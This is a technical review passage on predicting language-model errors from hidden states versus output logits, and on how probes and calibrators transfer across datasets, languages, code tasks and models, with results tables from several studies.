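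The last hidden state contains far more information than the top probability, but essentially nothing beyond the full set of logits. Thousands of directions in the hidden state have no effect on the probabilities of four lettered options, but moving along them changes the logits of other tokens. A linear probe's score, w · h, where h is the hidden state, is a weighted sum of the logits, with weights W(WᵀW)⁻¹w, where W is the unembedding matrix.

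One of Kazei's probes used the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B at the end of the question to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question. Kazei then passed the probe's direction through the output matrix. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had mostly detected the word the model was about to write.

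Still, h is more convenient than the logits. In Qwen3-1.7B, the logit vector is about 74 times longer than h, so h is easier to learn from when labels are scarce. Xie and colleagues also found that h worked better than the logits as input to adaptive temperature scaling (ATS).

Earlier layers may contain more information than the output, because each layer can discard some of what it receives. But every activation is a function of the text so far, so anyone with the model's weights can compute it from the text. In practice, the dispute is about whether a small classifier trained on a limited number of labels predicts errors better from hidden states or from the output.

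### A test of added value

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a strong predictor built from the output. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a multiple-choice computer-security test and on recalling the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry counted as correct.

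The baseline used five blocks of information: the answer's identity, its surface form (such as its length), its text, the generation signals (token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples), and the question. A separate logistic regression turned each block into a score, and another logistic regression combined the five scores, a method called stacking. A logistic regression trained on hidden states from 70% of the way through the model then supplied a sixth score, and the combining regression was refitted with all six. The combining regression trained only on scores for answers that the individual regressions had not trained on, so a block could not gain weight by overfitting.

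Stacking also prevents thousands of activations from outweighing a few useful features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an earlier analysis that compressed 24,576 activations together with a handful of output features. The output features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was effectively a probe on hidden states alone.

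The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

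Hidden states improved on the baseline in every row, and all the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The gain was smallest on recall, even though the probe itself performed best there. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the same identifiers often appeared in both the training and test data. That left almost no room for improvement. Li and colleagues also took the hidden state from a separate statement about each identifier. This raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only to 0.004.

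A strong probe can also add little if it detects the same errors as output confidence. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and low output confidence flags 40 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.80. A probe that flags the same answers also has an AUROC of 0.80 but adds nothing. If the probe is equally accurate but its mistakes are independent of the output's, combining the two raises AUROC to about 0.90 and lowers the best achievable Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. The probe's own AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

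Llama's gain from hidden states on multiple choice shrank when the baseline included the full response instead of only the text of the selected option. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, and its gain barely changed.

Removing the generation signals had a much larger effect. For Qwen on multiple choice, the baseline fell to 0.568 and the apparent gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined predictor got worse. For Llama, the gain rose from 0.060 to 0.222. Comparing hidden states with only the remaining features would have greatly overstated how much hidden states add.

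The gain also depended on the classifier. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the logistic regression on hidden states with a small neural network like SAPLMA's reduced the gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. Qwen's generation signals alone scored 0.006 higher than the stacked baseline, so the logistic regression's gain over the best simple alternative was about 0.023.

### A direction for correct answers

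*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for hidden states. Its method uses fifty questions with known answers. For each question, it takes the hidden states at roughly 70% of the model's depth and subtracts the average for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer. The average of these differences is the correctness direction, and a new answer's score is the projection of its hidden state onto that direction.

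Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers is essential. Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the hidden state for a question with no answer. This gave a very consistent direction, but on ARC-Challenge it chose the right answer only 26% to 35% of the time in three small models, compared with 45% to 67% for the correctness direction. The no-answer direction mostly captured the difference between having an answer and not having one.

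For Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Challenge, the correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This test treated every option as a separate case, including options the model would not have chosen, so it measured how well each score separates correct options from incorrect ones rather than how well it predicts the model's own mistakes.

The baseline was also weak. It scored the text of each option without showing the model the other options. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was only 48% with this scoring, compared with 80% using the direction. The probabilities of lettered options would probably have been a stronger baseline.

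The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where a model may assign a higher probability to a misconception than to the truth. A direction fitted on fifty TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. However, true and false answers in this dataset may also differ in style, such as how cautiously they are worded. A classifier trained only on the text of the same fifty questions would show how much of the gain comes from style.

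### Near-orthogonal directions

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.31 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). They concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent parts of the hidden space.

Their transfer results partly support this. The ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points and reduced it on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, by 11 to 27 points. But it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 points, even though its cosine similarity with the direction fitted on biology was below 0.16. The biology direction did not improve accuracy there.

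Near-perpendicular directions can produce similar scores because hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others. For example, the directions (0.3, 0.954, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.954) have a cosine of 0.09. If the dimensions vary independently, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91. Different directions can also have the same effect on a model. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, and moving the hidden state along any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals.

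*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that accuracy and stated confidence have nearly perpendicular directions in a model's activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between them stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The activations predicted accuracy well, so the model's stated confidence evidently leaves out information that they contain. But this doesn't show that the token probabilities leave out that information too, because the comparison is only with stated confidence.

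### Controls for difficulty, length and token confidence

Kapoor and colleagues' experiments suggested that a probe may mostly detect hard questions. Kazei tested this on 784 factual questions, with four baselines that used only the question, its subject or its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state at the end of the question was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting whether the answer would be right. Among obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

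Hidden states added much more for Llama-3.2-3B than for the Qwen models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, the gain was 24.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that post-training may be responsible, because Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. However, the baselines did not include token probabilities, so some of the signal in Llama's hidden states may also be available from its output.

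Kirin controlled for both difficulty and token confidence. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it stated an answer. On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then generated a second, harder set and added features of the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. The table gives AUROCs for that set and for GSM8K.

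| Test | Baseline | Baseline alone | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first 48 tokens | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Logic, first 48 tokens | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| GSM8K, first 96 tokens | Token confidence and problem features | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
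| GSM8K, before the final-answer line | Length and token confidence | 0.731 | 0.797 | 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) |

On the logic puzzles, the question features reduced the gain by about two thirds, although the method of combining the predictors also changed between the first two rows. The probe also ranked two answers to the same puzzle better than chance, so some signal beyond difficulty remained. The last row has a clear interval but is harder to interpret, because the conclusion often appears before the final-answer line, and a probe there may be evaluating an existing answer rather than predicting one.

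Much of the signal was also in the visible text. A fine-tuned text classifier, DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.770 on the first set of puzzles using only the prompt and the same 48 tokens, about the same as the probe. This fits the earlier finding that sentence embeddings could match a frozen probe. A second text classifier scored only 0.552, far below the probe, so a poor result from one text classifier does not show that the text lacks the information.

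The length and style of the reasoning explain much of the signal in ordinary reasoning models too. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard mathematics problems. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as evidence that a probe uses information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction.

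They also tested whether a probe could find the step after which the model could no longer reach the right answer. This step usually comes late, so their baseline was a rule that predicted a late step from the length of the reasoning alone. For the smaller model, a probe trained for this task never beat the rule in ten runs.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. Output-based predictors could not recover the rest. This is compatible with the algebra if the remaining signal comes from earlier layers or from details of the logits that those predictors did not use.

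The choice of data can also make hidden states look more informative than they are. Servedio et al. (2025) point out that studies of truthfulness in hidden states often used unrealistic synthetic data, which limits what those studies show about text a model writes itself.

### Earlier layers and languages other than English

Some of the best evidence for using earlier layers comes from questions in languages other than English. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested Llama 3 on MMLU in 15 languages. Its ECE was 0.046 in English but averaged 0.231 in the other languages. They multiplied the hidden state at each layer by the output matrix W and recorded the resulting probability of the model's final answer. Calibration was best at the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best at an earlier layer within the last quarter of the network. They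 suspect that training mostly on English adapts the last layer to English and makes it work less well for other languages.

For each language, their method, LACE, uses labelled validation questions to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, then averages the probabilities from those layers. The table compares LACE with the last layer alone and with one set of layers shared by all languages. Aya is a multilingual model. The AUROC column gives the values before temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

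| Model and layers | ECE | ECE with temperature | ECE with isotonic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, last layer | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.202 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3, shared set | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3, LACE | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.729 |
| Aya, last layer | 0.244 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.683 |
| Aya, shared set | 0.131 | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.686 |
| Aya, LACE | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.684 |

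LACE has an advantage in the ECE comparison because it fits a separate correction for each language, while the last-layer corrections are the same for all languages. Using the shared set of layers makes the comparison fairer. With isotonic regression, this set more than halves Llama 3's ECE relative to the last layer but improves Aya's only slightly.

The AUROC column is more relevant to whether earlier layers add information. AUROC rises by about 0.10 for Llama 3, and LACE raised it from 0.652 to 0.794 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fitting one temperature per language could not have produced these gains, because it would barely change how answers rank within a language. Aya's AUROC hardly changes, so its earlier layers mainly improve the scale of its confidence scores.

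Even the result for Llama does not show that the last layer lacks the information, because the comparison uses only one number from that layer, the probability of the chosen answer. This probability is computed over the whole vocabulary, so a model that puts weight on tokens other than the option letters will look underconfident. Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one might recover some of the gain, and a classifier that uses more of the final logits might too.

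On mathematics problems that the model solved step by step, LACE lowered the average ECE from 0.384 to 0.193 in languages other than English, but it raised the ECE in English from 0.148 to 0.181.

### What a claim of extra information must beat

Hidden states should be compared with one predictor that combines the other available sources, not with each source separately. This predictor should use the question, measures of its difficulty, the text of the full response, the spread of probability over the vocabulary, and the probabilities of all the options in the format that works best for the model. The learning method also matters, since a logistic regression on Subhnil and colleagues' eleven text features did worse than the boosted decision trees they used as their baseline. For a claim about the last layer in particular, the strictest baseline is a classifier trained on all the logits.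 Based on the algebra, this classifier should be hard to beat.

Testing whether a probe is useful in practice requires a somewhat different comparison. Li and colleagues' baseline uses several sampled responses to each question, and one of Kirin's question features is the correct option, which users wouldn't know in advance. A probe that only matches such a baseline adds no information to it, but may still be the better tool because it uses activations the model has already computed.

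Li and colleagues, Kirin, and Subhnil and colleagues all used AUROC to measure what hidden states add, but AUROC doesn't show how much they improve the final probabilities. Measuring that would require recalibrating the predictor with and without hidden states, using the same labels, and comparing the Brier score or NLL on new questions.

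## Does a calibrator carry over to new datasets and tasks?

How well a calibrator works on new questions depends on how much they differ from its training questions. The smallest change is a new subject in the same format. Larger changes, in increasing order, are a new dataset of the same kind, a new format or language, and a new domain, such as mathematics after training on trivia. The result also depends on the metric, because a probe may still rank answers well (measured by AUROC) after its confidences have stopped matching accuracy (measured by ECE and the Brier score).

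### New subjects and new datasets

Calibration, at least, carries over well to new subjects. On MMLU subjects left out of its training, Thermometer had an ECE close to that of a temperature fitted with those subjects' labels. ATS lowered ECE on MMLU after training only on general instructions.

Yang and colleagues tested larger changes with their linear probes, which predict a model's success rate from its activations at the end of the question. They trained each probe on one dataset and applied it to the others. The table gives the Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B, measured against success rates. On this measure, a constant confidence of 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25.

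| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 49% | 2% | 93% | 90% | 47% | 70% |
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.189 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.276 | 0.100 |

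Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH do only slightly worse when applied to the other dataset. This is weak evidence that they learned something specific to mathematics, because the probe trained on MMLU does almost as well on both. The model answers at least 90% of these questions correctly, so any probe that returns high confidences will score well.

The two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, are more informative. The TriviaQA probe scores 0.040 on SimpleQA, whereas a constant confidence of 49%, the model's accuracy on the probe's training data, would score about 0.22. The probe evidently assigned lower confidence to the new questions, which were harder. Still, a constant confidence of 2%, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, would do better, scoring below 0.02. The SimpleQA probe does worse on TriviaQA than a constant 0.5, probably because its training data contained very few correct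 answers.

Which probe does better also varies between models. On AIME, the MATH probe does better than the GSM8K probe for Olmo, but worse for gpt-oss-20b (0.253 versus 0.125).

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tried to improve probes that run before the model answers, which take little compute but are usually less accurate than probes that run afterwards. Kale first trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, using the usual labels of right and wrong, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's confidence from the hidden state before the answer. If the first probe gives a right answer a confidence of 0.7, the second trains on 0.7 instead of 1, which is a less noisy target.

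Kale tested this on five open-weight models and nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives the ECE, averaged over models, for probes trained on 500 examples.

| Tested on | Ordinary probe before the answer | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| New dataset, same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| New domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

Within a domain, distillation improved calibration for all five models at this training size, and by nearly as much on new datasets as on the training datasets. With only 25 training examples, it made calibration on new datasets slightly worse for two of the five. Moving to a new dataset also worsened calibration more than distillation improved it, so the distilled probe was worse calibrated on a new dataset than the ordinary probe was on its training dataset.

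None of these errors is small. Kale selected the questions so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of a dataset. A constant confidence of 0.5 would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15. A probe with an ECE of 0.273 still needs recalibration before anyone can read its output as a probability.

### New formats and languages

A probe can fail when the question format changes, even if the subjects stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues found this when they moved their probe from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. One possible reason is that a probe picks up any feature that accompanied correct answers in its training data, whether or not the model used that feature to reach them.

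In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to restrict the predictor to information the model uses. In one of their tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't change the comparison, lowered the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but it lowered the AUROC of a probe at the last prompt token from 0.955 to 0.627.

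Their approach begins by locating the quantities that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as whether the price is below the upper limit. They run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy part of the source's hidden state into the base's:

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The operation replaces the base's position along these directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the base's hidden state unchanged. For example, if the base's hidden state is (2, 1), the source's is (5, 7), and R picks out the first dimension, then h′ is (5, 1). The model then continues from h′. Training adjusts R until the model answers as it should if only the chosen quantity had come from the source. The directions in R then form a causal subspace, because changing the hidden state along them changes the answer in the expected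 way.

Huang and colleagues derive two predictors from this subspace. Counterfactual simulation copies a new input's component in the subspace into several inputs that the model handled correctly, and measures how consistently the model then gives the expected answer. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the quantity's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value as the score. A hidden state that doesn't clearly encode any value suggests that the model's calculation has failed.

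Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of ten altered versions of five tasks, with changes such as typing errors, new languages and added text. On the version with the lira sign, it reached 0.856, compared with 0.631 for output confidence. In one task, the model has to work out which of two people received something. When the names were translated into another language, counterfactual simulation still scored 0.997, while the last-token probe fell to 0.607.

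These are favourable cases because researchers already knew how models solve the tasks. MMLU questions have little in common except their format, and on unaltered ones counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 of output confidence.

### Correct programs and correct verdicts

Code is a harder test of the same idea. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem, then judge whether each program was correct with a one-word answer, yes or no. They got the labels by running the programs on test cases. The predictors had two separate targets, whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict was correct. These differ when, for example, the model correctly answers no for a faulty program.

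The predictors were tested for transfer between programming languages (Python, C++ and Java) and between two sets of Python problems. In the language tests, no problem appeared in both training and testing, even translated into another language. The two Python sets were LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that require software libraries.

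Campos and colleagues compared six predictors. They used output confidence, an ordinary linear probe and the two causal methods for both targets, and LAT and EigenScore only for program correctness. For the causal methods, they looked for six directions in the hidden states that control the verdict. The value probe, their version of value probing, uses a hidden state's coordinates along these directions to estimate the probability that the verdict is yes. The further this probability is from ½, the more confidence the probe assigns to the verdict. LAT finds the main direction in which the hidden states of passing and failing programs differ, and EigenScore measures the spread of the hidden states of several programs for the same problem.

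The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
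| Qwen, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, output confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

For Qwen, switching to a new programming language removed most of the ordinary probe's lead over output confidence, while the causal methods kept about three quarters of theirs. The value probe beat the best non-causal predictor by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). The choice of directions matters as well as their number, since value probes on six random directions at the same layer had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61 on the new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe, even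 though it requires 16 extra runs of the model for each program.

The advantage didn't extend to gpt-oss, where neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. In some of its layers, copying the learned directions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probes in those layers had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. A direction can control a verdict without showing whether the verdict is right. If a model's correct and mistaken approvals are equally strong, a direction that encodes "yes" won't distinguish between them.

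Performance dropped more when the benchmark changed. When Campos and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all three trained predictors for Qwen fell slightly below chance. The pass and acceptance rates they report suggest a reason. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen is right about 76% of the time when it accepts a program and about 74% when it rejects one. On BigCodeBench, its rejections are still right 74% of the time, but its approvals are right only 46% of the time, because it accepts 72% of the programs and only 40% pass. Signs of a firm "yes" would therefore tend to accompany correct verdicts on LiveCodeBench but often incorrect ones on BigCodeBench.

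Predictions of program correctness transferred better. Qwen predictors trained on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 of predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself. In a new programming language, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.878 to 0.790 but stayed above that of output confidence (0.755). For gpt-oss, no trained predictor was significantly better than output confidence after the language changed.

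These predictions hold up mainly because they reflect which problems are hard for the model, and a hard problem tends to stay hard in another language. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the problem, before Qwen had written any code. In a familiar language, this probe had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe applied after the finished program. For gpt-oss, the later probe did clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.720 for the earlier one.

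A predictor that reflects only the difficulty of the problem can have a high AUROC computed over all programs together. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every predictor's AUROC after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64. The predictors can help decide which problems need testing, but they are poor at picking the best candidate program for a given problem.

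EigenScore has no fitted parameters that could go out of date. However, it predicted whether Qwen would solve a LiveCodeBench problem barely better than chance (AUROC 0.504), so there was almost no predictive power to lose.

### New domains

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first broad tests of transfer between different kinds of task. The team used ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and trained linear probes at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On data similar to their training data, the probes for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the lowest logit among the answer's tokens.

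When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe to a different dataset, its AUROC was usually above 0.5 but rarely higher than that of the logits alone. Most of the exceptions were between datasets that require the same skill. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among three sets that require common sense. The evaluation also favored the probes, because Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on each target dataset. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which gave credit to probes that ranked answers backwards.

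Calibration suffers more than ranking in the worst cases. Yang and colleagues' probe trained on GSM8K has a Brier score of 0.604 on SimpleQA, so its confidence is typically off by nearly 0.8. Transfer to MMLU was less harmful. The TriviaQA and GSM8K probes scored 0.121 and 0.114 there, close to the 0.100 of a probe trained on MMLU.

Kale's distilled probes did badly in new domains. Their ECE was between 0.56 and 0.63 at every training size, while assigning confidences of 0 and 1 at random would give an ECE of about 0.5. They beat the ordinary probes at only three of the seven sizes, and neither kind improved steadily with more training examples.

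### What goes wrong

Changes in accuracy explain much of the loss of calibration. The model gpt-oss-20b answers 96% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 4% of SimpleQA questions. A predictor that always returned 0.96 would have a Brier score of at least 0.84 on SimpleQA. The GSM8K probe scored 0.863 there because its confidence stayed almost as high as its training accuracy. Olmo's probe scored 0.604, while always returning 0.93 would have scored about 0.84, so its confidence did fall on the new questions, but not nearly enough. Shifting the intercept can correct such errors without changing the ranking.

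Changes in accuracy can't fully explain the errors, however. Accuracy in Kale's experiments was always between 35% and 65%, so a change in it could put a calibrated probe's average confidence off by at most about 0.3, but the measured errors were twice that. The hidden states may also shift. A probe's log-odds are w · h + b, so if the states in a new domain all lie further along w and the log-odds rise by 5, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.993. This shift would also preserve the ranking. Kale reports only ECE for new domains, so the results don't show whether the probes' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

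Losses in AUROC need a different explanation. A probe that has learned which topics a model often gets wrong will be useful where those topics recur, but of little use elsewhere. This fits the transfer between sets of factual questions, the success of Campos and colleagues' predictors on programs rather than verdicts, and Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the question alone could be enough to match a frozen probe.

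Orgad and colleagues propose instead that models represent truthfulness separately for each skill. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular correctness directions for different datasets, which fits this proposal, although such directions can still give similar scores. Poor transfer doesn't prove the proposal, because a probe trained on one dataset may learn a direction that works only on that dataset, even if a more general one exists.

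### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for such a general direction by training probes on many datasets at once (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024). They collected 49 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentence completion, and kept eight for testing. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other used the difference between the average activations for true and false texts.

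The table gives the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the last row gives the results of asking the model whether each text is correct, after showing it a few examples that varied with the setting.

| Method | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on 41 datasets from other tasks | With other datasets from the same task added | With the test datasets' own training data added |
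|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.4 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Difference of averages | 50.7 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Asking the model | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |

A probe trained on one dataset was nearly useless on the others. A probe trained on 41 datasets outperformed the model's own confidence estimates, even on kinds of task that were not in its training data. The number of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

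This weakens the claim that each skill has an entirely separate representation of truth. But unlike in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, many of the wrong answers did not come from the model being tested. They were incorrect options from multiple-choice tests or false answers that Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write. Recognizing false text is a different task from predicting the model's own mistakes, and text written by GPT-4 may share stylistic features that a probe can detect across datasets. The advantage over asking the model also varied. For the difference of averages, it was 18 points with Mistral-7B but only 1.2 with Llama-2-13B-Chat. These results measure classification accuracy, which does not show whether a probe's confidences are calibrated.

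In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained one probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together and compared its Brier scores with those of probes trained on either dataset alone. On AIME, the mixed probe did better than both single-dataset probes for all three models. On MATH, it did worse than the GSM8K probe for all three, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.068 to 0.138. On MMLU, mixing helped only gpt-oss-20b. The more dependable benefit was that one probe could serve both training domains. Olmo's mixed probe scored 0.115 on TriviaQA and 0.037 on GSM8K, almost as good as the specialized probes.

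Causal subspaces are a less general remedy because they need a task whose structure someone can describe in advance. Campos and colleagues' results for gpt-oss also show that a subspace can control the answer without yielding a useful predictor. Causal subspaces did reduce the loss for Qwen's verdicts in new programming languages, and the value probe takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe. Users would still have to check the learned directions on held-out labelled data.

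### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

Another proposal is to train the probe on something other than correctness. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

H = −Σₖ pₖ · ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If eight answers out of ten amount to "Paris" and two to "Lyon", the entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero. A semantic entropy probe, as *ShED-HD* (2025) describes it, learns to predict whether this entropy is high or low from the hidden states of a single answer. Training requires repeated sampling but no correct answers, and once trained, the probe needs no further samples.

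*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected errors on new data better than probes trained on correctness, including in long answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Hidden states also predicted semantic entropy with a higher AUROC than they predicted accuracy. The paper suggests this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness may therefore have to rely on patterns that hold only in its training dataset.

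Like self-consistency, semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. It also isn't a probability of being right, so turning it into one requires a fit to labelled answers, which can fail when accuracy changes, as with any other calibrator. Zollo and colleagues' results for BASC showed that a method that predicts agreement can still be miscalibrated on a new dataset, even without such a fit.

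## Does a calibrator carry over to other models and to agents?

The transfer tests so far used different questions with the same model. Changing the model raises a more basic problem, because a calibrator that takes hidden states as input works only on vectors of the length it was built for.

A probe may not transfer even between hidden states of equal length, because the positions in the vector can mean different things. In the toy model from the first section, the hidden state h is (2, 1) and the logits are 3, 2 and 1. Swapping the two numbers in h and the two columns of W leaves the logits, and so the model's behavior, unchanged. But a probe with weights (1, −1) gives a confidence of σ(1) = 0.73 on the original model and σ(−1) = 0.27 on the swapped one.

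A temperature avoids this problem because it is a single number that can divide any model's logits. A judge that takes the question and answer as text also avoids it, because it doesn't use the other model's activations.

### Temperatures and judges from another model

Shen and colleagues used Thermometer to predict a temperature for each MMLU subject from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat 7B, then applied these temperatures to the 13B and 70B versions. Calibration improved for both larger models. Reusing the temperatures saves computation because Thermometer needs training data from only the smallest model.

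However, the baseline was the larger models without any correction. A single temperature shared by all subjects had already removed most of the 7B model's error, and it might have done much the same for the larger models. The three models also come from the same developer and had similar training, so the result is little evidence about other model families.

Kapoor and colleagues tested a judge from a different model family by training Mistral 7B to predict which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. Mistral predicted this with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did, so a model is not necessarily the best predictor of its own errors. Mistral may have done better simply because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

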